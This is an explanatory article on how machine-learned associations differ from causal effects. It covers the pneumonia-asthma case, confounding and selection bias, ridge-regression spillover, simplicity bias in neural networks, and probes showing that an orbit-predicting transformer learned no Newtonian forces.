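# Inductive bias and learned associations: how to tell whether a machine-learned finding reflects a real cause or mechanism

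## What a learned association says, and what a causal claim adds

Machine learning builds predictors from examples. In supervised learning, its most common form, each example pairs inputs, such as a patient's age, heart rate and medical history, with a known outcome, such as whether the patient died. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until the function's output comes close to the recorded outcomes. The resulting function is the model. A learned association is any regularity between inputs and outcome that the model uses to predict, whatever produces that regularity. Which associations a model learns depends on the data and on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning everything except the data that leads it to one pattern rather than another that fits equally well.

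People often want more than prediction from a learned association. They want to know whether the input causes the outcome, and how, so that they can act on it. A study of pneumonia patients in American hospitals is a well-known example of what can go wrong when they do.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a team of computer scientists, statisticians and doctors wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults hospitalized with pneumonia at 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients, using facts from the start of each hospital stay, and tested them on the remaining 4,352. For seven of the eight models, no more than two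 patients had died among the tenth of test patients the model rated safest, a group of roughly 435.

One of the team's methods produces if-then rules that a person can read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that this method learned a rule that made no medical sense: patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was not peculiar to that method. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analyzed the same 14,199 records with a newer method, which is also readable because it adds up a separate curve for each input, and again found that asthma was associated with a lower risk of death.

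Asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. Caruana (2017), in the lecture *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. The association was real, and anyone who had counted the deaths would have found it. But if a hospital had used it as intended, the model would have classed asthmatics as low-risk, and doctors would have sent them home, away from the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

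The team did not let that happen. Their most accurate models were neural networks, whose inner workings nobody could interpret. The researchers reasoned that a network trained on the same records must have learned the asthma pattern too, and perhaps others that nobody had thought of. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight, so that a person could reset the weight on asthma by hand. Their worry about other patterns was justified, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk in the 2015 model. The 1990s study had missed both patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains them too.

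Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think that resetting the asthma weight addresses the wrong problem. In their view, the model correctly estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, but doctors needed to know the chance of surviving without it. The original team understood this difference. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who ran the rule-learning program, pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that a model trained on inpatients learns about deaths among inpatients. Cooper and colleagues explicitly stated their bridging assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Lasko and colleagues seem right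 that changing one weight fixes only the violation somebody noticed and leaves every other input resting on the same assumption.

### What a good test score certifies

A flexible enough model can fit its training examples by relying on accidental patterns in that sample, which is called overfitting. Those patterns do not repeat in new cases, so testing on patients held back from training reveals overfitting as a drop in the score. A common score is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 4,352 held-out patients, the 2015 model scored about 0.86 and logistic regression about 0.84.

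A score like this shows how well a model predicts new cases from the same source. The held-out pneumonia patients were treated in the same 78 hospitals over the same eighteen months as the training patients, by doctors who sent asthmatics to intensive care. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk is therefore right about these patients, and correcting it to treat asthma as dangerous would lower its test score. Caruana (2022), in the lecture *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, concludes that the same model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to asthmatics under the care they actually get, but needs repair before it can guide treatment. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, contrast machine learning, where a model counts as good when it predicts held-out data, with physics, where a theory is also expected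 to explain several kinds of data and connect with principles physicists already have reason to trust.

A prediction model can harm patients without becoming less accurate once doctors rely on it. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model is accurate. But these tumours also respond best to palliative radiotherapy. If doctors withhold it from patients with a short predicted survival, those patients die even sooner, and the predictions still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out the general conditions for this in a simple case with a yes-or-no treatment and a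 yes-or-no patient feature. Some models in that setting harm a group of patients while their ability to rank patients stays the same or improves.

### Prediction, effect and mechanism

Somebody who reports that X "matters for" Y could mean any of these:

- X predicts Y. Knowing X improves one's guess about Y.
- Changing X changes Y. If somebody alters X, Y will come out differently.
- X changes Y through these steps. There is a particular chain of events between them, and one can name its links.

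Probability notation can distinguish prediction from causation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases in which X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)), which uses notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, is the probability of Y when somebody intervenes to set X to x, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The causal effect of X on Y is the change in Y when an intervention sets X to one value instead of another. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) contrast the blood pressure of patients who take a drug with that of patients to whom somebody gives it. Most people who take a blood-pressure drug do so because their pressure is high, so taking the drug can predict a high reading even if the drug lowers it. We can check the prediction against held-out records of the same kind, as van Aalst and colleagues point out, but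 not the effect. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a region's birth rate from its stork population and a government that imports storks to raise the birth rate.

In this notation, the pneumonia team had a good estimate of P(death | asthma). But the decision depended on P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), and the records contained no patients treated at home.

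A mechanism is the set of parts and steps through which a cause produces its effect. It is worth knowing because it continues to hold under interventions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by giving each variable a fixed function of its direct causes, which holds unless an intervention replaces it. The asthma case shows why a causal claim without the steps can still mislead. One could argue that in those 78 hospitals a history of asthma really did lower a patient's risk of dying, because it alarmed the doctors, who chose intensive care, which saved lives. Somebody who knew only that asthma lowered the risk might still send the patient home, without realizing that this would remove the intensive care that lowered it.

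Accurate predictions do not establish the mechanism either. Hogg and Villar give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions as accurately as Kepler's ellipses did. They say astronomers preferred Kepler's account because the ellipses fitted with Copernicus's Sun-centred system and Newton's theory of gravity.

### Where an association can come from

If X predicts Y, X may cause Y. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) list the alternatives: a common cause, Y causing X, selection, and chance.

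A common cause of X and Y is a confounder. The 2015 pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients whose records had no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. How ill a patient is affects both whether doctors order the test and whether the patient dies, so cancelling the test would not help anyone live longer.

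In reverse causation, Y causes X. Lasko and colleagues warn about models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from records that include the start of antibiotics. Antibiotics predict sepsis very well because doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis.

Selection is harder to see. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases where the collider has a certain value creates an association between its causes. Griffith and colleagues imagine a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly related inside the school, since a pupil who got in without being good at sport is probably good at lessons. They describe the same problem in COVID-19 data. Early in the pandemic, to simplify a little, the UK tested health workers whatever their symptoms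 and other people only when they were ill enough for hospital. Among people who were tested, health workers therefore looked less severely ill than everyone else, even if their work exposed them to worse disease.

Selective admission could also help explain why asthmatics appeared safer, although Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to treatment. Every patient in the records was an inpatient. If doctors admitted asthmatics with pneumonia mild enough that anyone else would have been sent home, the asthmatics in the database were less ill to begin with and would have looked safer even if intensive care had done nothing for them. The association alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

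The remaining explanation is chance. In the 2015 model, the risk of dying appears to fall for patients over 100. Very few patients were older than 95, the error bars for those ages are wide, and Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, though they say that people who live that long may be unusually robust.

A held-out test is designed to catch only one item on this list, chance. A confounder, a reversed cause or a selection rule operates in the held-out cases as it did in the training cases, and Griffith and colleagues note that each can improve prediction. A model of test results built in London will do well in the North East of England if the same sort of people get tested in both places, but it will do badly at predicting who is infected in the general population.

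*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a 2024 meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of dying were 0.78 times as high for patients with asthma as for those without it, and 0.73 times as high among hospitalised patients. It concludes that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%". The 22% is a reduction in odds, which differs slightly from a reduction in risk. "Reduced" also implies that asthma caused the lower odds, but earlier care, closer monitoring or selective admission could also produce them.

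### A worked example

Suppose that half of a population has some condition Z. X occurs in 80% of the people with Z and in 20% of the people without it. Y occurs in 60% of the people with Z and in 10% of the people without it. X has no effect on Y at all. For 1,000 people the counts are:

| | People with X | of whom have Y | People without X | of whom have Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z present (500) | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
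| Z absent (500) | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 500 | 250 | 500 | 100 |

Y occurs in 250 of the 500 people with X (50%) and in 100 of the 500 people without X (20%). X is a good predictor of Y. Any sensible algorithm would find the association, and a test on another thousand people from the same population would confirm it.

If we intervene and give X to all 1,000 people, the 500 with Z still have it, and because X has no effect on Y, 60% of them (300) get Y. Of the 500 people without Z, another 50 get Y, for a total of 350, or 35%. Taking X away from everybody gives the same total. So P(Y | do(X = present)) and P(Y | do(X = absent)) are both 35%, while P(Y | X = present) is 50% and P(Y | X = absent) is 20%. The whole gap between 50% and 20% arises because 400 of the 500 people with X also have Z, compared with 100 of the 500 people without X.

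If the data include Z, the analyst can see the problem in the table, because the rate of Y is the same with and without X in each of the first two rows. The adjustment formula turns that row-by-row comparison into an estimate of the causal effect. If nobody recorded Z, the analyst has only the bottom row. The same counts, 250 out of 500 and 100 out of 500, could come from a population with no Z, where half the people have X and X really does raise the chance of Y from 20% to 50%. In that population, giving X to everyone would raise the rate of Y to 50%, and removing X would cut it to 20%. Records of a million people would give more precise proportions but would fit both populations equally well.

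Two causal models can give the same predictions even when treatment helps in one and harms in the other. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a paper on how decision-makers learn from AI predictions, describes an outcome that equals a patient characteristic, plus a treatment level times its effect per unit, plus random noise. Treatment is beneficial in one version, where its level averages 1 and each unit adds 1 to the outcome, and harmful in the other, where its level averages −1 and each unit subtracts 1. Treatment contributes +1 on average in both versions, so the patient characteristic and the outcome have exactly the same joint distribution. The best predictor from that characteristic is therefore also the same, and it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predictions match the average outcomes. Such ambiguity is normal, since Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all systems of mechanisms,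 in a technical sense of "almost all", observational data alone do not determine what interventions would do.

Finding out which kind of population one is in takes further checks. In order, these cover the algorithm that found the association, the data it learned from, rival models that predict equally well, causal estimates from observational data, experiments that set X directly, and the wording of the claim.

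## How the choice of algorithm decides which association is found

Two algorithms trained on the same records can predict equally well and still give weight to different inputs. Checking how much of an association comes from the algorithm is therefore a useful step before asking whether confounding or selection explains it.

### Why examples never settle the pattern

Any finite set of examples fits many patterns. If three points on a graph line up, a straight line passes through them, but so do infinitely many curves that differ from it elsewhere. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples, as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and Desjardins. Bias in this sense is not a fault, because an algorithm without it could repeat its examples but could not make predictions for new cases.

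Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds and disliked all of them. Four possibilities remain for the other two, and two rules for predicting them fare like this:

| Kind 7 is really | Kind 8 is really | Mistakes by the rule "neither is tasty" | Mistakes by the rule "only kind 8 is tasty" |
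|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1 | 0 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty | tasty | 2 | 1 |

If all four possibilities count equally, every rule averages one mistake in two predictions, the same as tossing a coin, even a rule that expects new bowls to be the opposite of the old ones.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result, one of several called no-free-lunch theorems. It concerns error on cases outside the training set, with each prediction counted as right or wrong. For any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many possible truths on which the first does better as on which the second does. This holds even if the first algorithm picks the model that scores best on held-back data and the second picks the worst. The result depends on right-or-wrong scoring,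 because some algorithms do have an advantage under squared error, as an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995), notes. In the oatmeal example, always answering "50% tasty" gives a squared error of 0.25 per bowl whatever the truth, while a definite answer averages 0.5 across the possible truths.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that no algorithm is more sensible than any other. They argue that giving every possible truth equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the cases already seen then carry no information about the others. They accept that no procedure that takes in only data can succeed everywhere, so every such procedure has a bias. But many standard methods also take in a stated class of candidate models, and the theory justifies those methods relative to that class. The person who chose the class must separately justify the assumption that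 it contains a model close to the truth.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the no free lunch theorems should play no part in choosing models, because real data look nothing like a random draw from all possible data. They measure a dataset's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For nearly all possible datasets, that program is not much shorter than the data. To show that real datasets are different, the team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections well below the length that random labels would need.

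Neural networks also lean toward simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Untrained language models with random weights produced repetitive strings far more often than irregular ones.

A preference for simple patterns is therefore likely to help with prediction, but I would trust it less as a guide to causes. "Asthmatics die of pneumonia less often" is a very simple pattern, and the true explanation, which involves intensive care, is more complicated. Compression also doesn't help with an unrecorded confounder like Z in the earlier worked example, because the records look the same whether the association comes from the confounder or from a real cause.

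### Where the bias enters

In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a review for physicists, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) trace inductive bias to nearly every decision in building a model, from preparing the data to setting the size of the training steps. An analyst can choose among biases but can't avoid having one. The decisions below most affect which input is credited with an association.

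People choose a model's inputs, and the model can attribute an outcome only to those inputs. If an unrecorded factor correlates with a recorded input, the model attributes the factor's effect to that input. The pneumonia models had no input for intensive care, so they attributed its benefit to asthma.

The model family also affects which associations are found. A model that fits a straight line for each input favours effects that rise or fall steadily, so it may give blood pressure a weight near zero if very low and very high values are both dangerous. Grosso and colleagues give a clearer example from physics, in which a model that strictly enforces a known symmetry cannot discover a violation of it. When a model finds no effect, it is worth checking whether its family could represent the effect in question.

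Many algorithms add a penalty on large coefficients to the training error. Ridge regression penalises the square of each coefficient. One coefficient of 1 adds the same penalty as four coefficients of 0.5, so ridge favours spreading weight across correlated inputs. The lasso penalises the absolute size, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero and favours a short list of inputs. The elastic net combines the two penalties. A short list of inputs is not necessarily a list of causes. In their review for ecologists, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022), Pichler and Hartig warn that such methods do not necessarily select the causal one of two correlated inputs.

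Decision trees divide cases into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 65. The usual algorithm is greedy, meaning that at each step it chooses the single split that reduces the error most and does not revise earlier splits. This favours whichever input is the strongest predictor on its own at that step. Suppose Y happens when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone predicts Y, so splitting on either one first would not reduce the error, even though the two together determine Y.

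A random forest averages many trees, and each split is chosen from a random subset of the inputs. If the real cause is not in that subset, the tree splits on a correlated input instead. The forest therefore tends to rely on a whole group of related inputs rather than on any one of them. Dropout, a common technique for neural networks, switches off random units during training and can have a similar effect.

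A neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its connections, also affects which associations it finds. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, favour patterns among neighbouring pixels. Graph networks favour relations along whatever links someone drew between the items.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error. Strong patterns reduce the error fastest, so the network tends to learn them first. If training stops as soon as the predictions look good, the model keeps those early patterns and may not have finished separating the contributions of correlated inputs.

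### A ridge regression that credits the wrong input

Suppose x1 and x2 each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and y equals x1. Changing x2 does nothing to y. Ridge regression predicts y as b1·x1 + b2·x2 and chooses the coefficients that minimise

average of (y − b1·x1 − b2·x2)² + λ(b1² + b2²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average here runs over the whole population, so sampling error plays no role. Setting the two derivatives to zero, with λ = 0.1, gives

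1.1·b1 + 0.9·b2 = 1
0.9·b1 + 1.1·b2 = 0.9

and the solution is b1 = 0.725 and b2 = 0.225.

The true coefficients, 1 and 0, would predict perfectly, but the penalty on them is 0.1. The ridge coefficients have a prediction error of 0.0149 and a penalty of 0.0576, for a lower total of 0.0725. The error is about 1.5% of the variance of y, which few people would notice in noisy data. But somebody who reads the coefficients as effects would expect y to rise by 0.225 when they raise x2 by one unit, and y would not change. They would also underestimate the effect of x1 by more than a quarter. If x1 and x2 both rise by one unit, the model predicts that y will rise by 0.95, and the true rise is 1. The two usually do move together in this population, so assigning part of x1's effect to x2 reduces accuracy very little.

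The strength of the penalty decides how much credit moves:

| Penalty λ | Coefficient of x1 (true effect 1) | Coefficient of x2 (true effect 0) | Prediction error, as a share of the variance of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 15% |

The correlation matters as well. With λ = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, x2 would get only about 0.05.

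A penalty is still useful because correlated inputs are hard to separate with ordinary regression in a finite, noisy sample. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of the two coefficients are about 2.3 times what they would be for uncorrelated inputs. The penalty makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. A lasso with the same λ would get this example nearly right, with coefficients of 0.95 and 0, because x1 is more strongly correlated with y than x2 is. But if measurement error in x1 were large enough that x2 correlated more strongly with y, the lasso would favour x2.

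### Testing algorithms on a known cause

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, call this movement of credit from a cause to a correlated input with no effect "causal spillover". They tested which common algorithms suffer from it using simulated data, where they knew the true effects.

Pichler and Hartig simulated data with five inputs. The outcome was x1 + x3 plus a little noise, so x1 and x3 each had an effect of 1 and the other three inputs had none. In one version all the inputs were independent, and in the other x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. They drew 1,000 observations, fitted each algorithm, and repeated this 500 times to average out chance variation.

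Forests and networks do not have coefficients, so the study compared models by their average conditional effects. An input's average conditional effect is how much the fitted model's prediction changes, per unit, when that input changes slightly and the others are held fixed, averaged over all observations. When the true effects are linear, it is directly comparable to a regression coefficient.

With independent inputs, the random forest underestimated the real effects, and boosted trees and the elastic net underestimated them by less. (Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each to the remaining errors.) A neural network with three hidden layers of 50 units was close to correct. Ordinary regression was correct, as theory guarantees for a problem like this.

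With the correlated pair, the random forest had the strongest spillover onto x2, followed by the elastic net and boosted trees. The neural network and ordinary regression still gave x2 an effect of approximately zero. Pichler and Hartig attribute the forest's spillover to its random hiding of inputs and the elastic net's to its penalty, much as in the ridge example.

The results for boosted trees surprised the researchers, who had expected what they call causal greediness, in which a model credits a strong input with the effect of a weaker, correlated one. To find the source of the errors, they boosted linear models instead of trees. Early models in the sequence did attribute the weaker input's effect to the stronger one, whose estimate reached about 1.5. Later models gradually corrected this until both estimates were right. Boosting by itself can therefore recover the effects, and the remaining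 bias probably comes from the trees.

The network's good result depended on training it without a penalty or dropout, which is unusual in practice. With 30% dropout, a network had biases similar to those of the random forest and the elastic net. When the correlation rose to 0.99, a plain network also failed where ordinary regression succeeded, though Pichler and Hartig think more observations might help. The plain network needed far more training steps to separate x1 from x2 than to predict y reasonably well, so the common practice of stopping training when the held-out error stops improving could leave the credit shared between the two variables. I find this dependence on training the most useful result in the study for judging a published model, because many published networks were trained with dropout, early stopping or both.

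The results above came from simulations with plenty of data and only five inputs. Pichler and Hartig also simulated 100 weakly correlated inputs with as few as 50 observations, too few for ordinary regression to produce a unique answer. Every machine-learning method was biased in this setting, with the smallest bias in the neural network and the elastic net and the largest in the random forest. The elastic net had an advantage because the true effects were linear, as it assumes.

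Algorithms have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of layers. Analysts usually try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest prediction error. Pichler and Hartig tried 1,000 combinations per algorithm and found that the best settings for predicting y differed from the best settings for estimating the effect of x1. For neural networks, one hidden layer was best for prediction at every sample size, while two or three were best for estimating the effect. For boosted trees, the best learning rate (how much each new tree may change the model) was always higher for estimating the effect. The ridge example suggests why. The squared error in its coefficient of x1 is 0.275², or about 0.076, which is five times the prediction error, so tuning for prediction barely penalizes a mistake that matters a great deal when estimating the effect.

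The two sets of results differed modestly. Pichler and Hartig find this reassuring, because tuning for the true effect in real data would require already knowing it. In a later workshop abstract, *Inductive bias in Machine Learning Models*, they again report that neural networks and boosted trees separate correlated inputs better than random forests do.

Their simulations had no hidden confounders, except in a separate lung cancer example, where the researchers used a known causal diagram to choose the inputs. Even an algorithm that separates x1 from x2 perfectly cannot separate x1 from an unmeasured variable.

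People who only want predictions have little reason to worry about spillover. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used all available inputs with predictors restricted to causal ones. The predictors with all the inputs were always more accurate, both on familiar data and in new settings. A model's success in a new setting is therefore weak evidence that its inputs are causes.

### Simplicity bias in neural networks

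Neural networks often work without an explicit penalty, but they still favour simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as present even before training. This bias helps explain why large networks predict new cases well instead of memorising old ones. It can also lead a network to learn a shortcut, an association that predicts well in the data at hand but is not the one the model was meant to learn.

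In an influential paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images made by stacking two small pictures. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other showed a car or a truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. After training, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it.

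In that task the digit was as reliable as the vehicle, so ignoring the vehicle did not reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues also built artificial data where relying on the simplest pattern did lower accuracy. They measured a pattern's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. The simplest input was uninformative for 10% of the cases, so a model that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other inputs needed a more complicated boundary but could give a perfect score. The networks still relied only on the simplest input, and training several networks and combining them did not fix this.

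Later results are less stark. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reexamined the digits and vehicles, focusing on the top-ranked components of a trained network, and found that networks generally do learn the vehicle half. Apparently a network can learn an input feature that hardly affects its final answers. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites evidence that two properties together determine which feature a network uses: how reliably the feature indicates the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. It also describes how a network can escape a shortcut. Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no error, so the few that contradict it dominate training. In capable models, those few can be enough to overcome the bias.

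The amount of data also affects which association is found. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how, treating learning as a way to write down the labels of N training examples in as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus N times the extra bits per example needed because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per example, while the sound pattern takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 extra bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 600 bits for the shortcut and 1,200 for the sound pattern, so the shortcut gives the shorter total. With 10,000, they are 5,100 and 2,100, so the sound pattern does. The switch comes at 2,500 examples, where saving 0.4 bits per example makes up for the extra 1,000 bits of description.

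Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit determined the label. The images also had a colour that was easy to use but only loosely tied to the label, and in some tests a small watermark that predicted the label very well but came in many patterns that a network would have to memorise. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the watermark tests, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, and then the networks switched to the watermark. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The images are semi-synthetic, and the features of real inputs are rarely so easy to separate. Still, the result suggests that more data brings a model closer to the best predictor, even when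 that is not the cause, and that the model may have relied on the cause earlier only because it preferred simple features.

The training procedure can also affect which association a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a faster method used by the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Ordinary gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones, while Muon evens out the updates and so learns them at about the same pace. The researchers added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the digit, and trained networks on these images with each method. They then tested the networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network trained by gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, and the one trained with Muon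 relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, and so a stronger feature, the network trained with Muon relied more on the shape.

In another experiment, a small network had to learn one mapping from four numbers to four outputs. The numbers came in seven codes, the network had seven output channels, and training covered only some of the pairings between codes and channels. Gradient descent found the underlying mechanism, the mapping common to all the pairings, and gave correct outputs for pairings absent from training. A simplified version of Muon also fitted the training pairings perfectly, but it memorised each one and failed on the rest.

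Goldblum and colleagues concluded that models generalise mainly because of their architecture, and that the choice of training method adds at most a small gain. I don't think the results from Dragutinović and colleagues contradict this. Goldblum and colleagues were describing accuracy on new cases, while Dragutinović and colleagues studied which of two useful features a network relies on, which an ordinary test score barely measures.

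### Questions for a particular finding

An algorithm can favour some associations over others regardless of the true cause. A random forest could well give two strongly correlated blood markers nearly equal importance even if only one had any effect, so similar importance scores are poor evidence that both do. A lasso tends to drop one of a correlated pair, so the dropped marker may still matter. With a neural network, it helps to know whether the developers used dropout, when they stopped training, and whether the credited feature is merely the easiest one to extract.

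One way to test whether a finding depends on the algorithm is to see whether an algorithm with a different bias credits the same input. Two random forests with different settings both withhold some inputs at random from each split, so their agreement means little. A forest and an ordinary regression make a better pair if there are many more observations than inputs and the relations are roughly linear. Refitting the same algorithm with a weaker penalty, or on half the data, is another test that takes little computation. If the credit moves from one input to another while the accuracy hardly changes, the data did not determine which one received it. Even agreement between two very different algorithms, as with the asthma pattern, does not establish the cause.

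Analysts can also apply Pichler and Hartig's design to their own data. They keep the real inputs with their correlations, invent an outcome that depends on one chosen input, train the algorithm on it, and check which inputs appear important. If an input with no effect on the invented outcome appears important, its importance for the real outcome needs other evidence.

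## Testing what a trained model has learned: the planetary orbit experiments

Comparing algorithms can show that a finding depends on the choice of algorithm. Researchers can also test what a single trained model has learned, though this is hard with hospital records, where nobody knows the full mechanism. Planetary orbits make a better test case because physicists know the mechanism and can also predict orbits without it. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so anyone who has fitted the ellipse can predict the planet's path. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly could rely on something like Newton's rule, something like Kepler's,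 or a patchwork of rules that resembles neither.

### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict planetary orbits. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, which came to 20 billion tokens (the units in which it reads its input). Each training sequence listed the positions of a star and its planets at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position, much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

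The team then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they briefly continued its training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If the network had been using something like forces to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Next they fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, to turn its predictions into a law. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m1)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1), where m1 is one of the two masses and r is the distance. Three of the five formulas contain a mass but no distance.

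Strange formulas could also come from a bad search, so Vafa and colleagues built an oracle as a control. This comparison model receives the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts a force from the two most similar cases it has seen. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. The researchers also trained a second network on systems of two bodies with similar masses, in case the large difference in mass between stars and planets had caused the wrong formulas. Its implied force was proportional to m1/exp(r), which is also wrong.

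### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on Newton's laws. To test for the laws more generally, Vafa and colleagues designed what they call an inductive bias probe. The idea comes from the no-free-lunch theorem described in the previous section: since examples alone never settle the pattern, the one that a network extends to new cases reveals its bias. For the orbits, the probe worked like this:

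1. The researchers described each moment of an orbit by its state, the six numbers that determine the planet's future under Newton's laws: relative position, relative velocity and the two masses.
2. They made 100 small datasets. Each one paired 100 orbit sequences with an invented output, a randomly weighted sum of the six state numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and recorded what each copy predicted for the same new inputs.
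4. They trained an oracle on the same 100 datasets, giving it the true state in place of the list of positions.
5. For pairs of new inputs, they compared the distance between the oracle's predictions with the distance between the network's. If the network extrapolated from the state as the oracle does, a plot of one distance against the other would follow a 45-degree line.

The plot was far from that line. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

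Othello gives a simpler version of the test. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and the state is the position of the pieces. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on 20 million games written as lists of moves. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. The researchers then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks to predict the labels. They checked whether different orders of moves that lead to the same board got the same prediction, and whether different boards often got different ones. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning.

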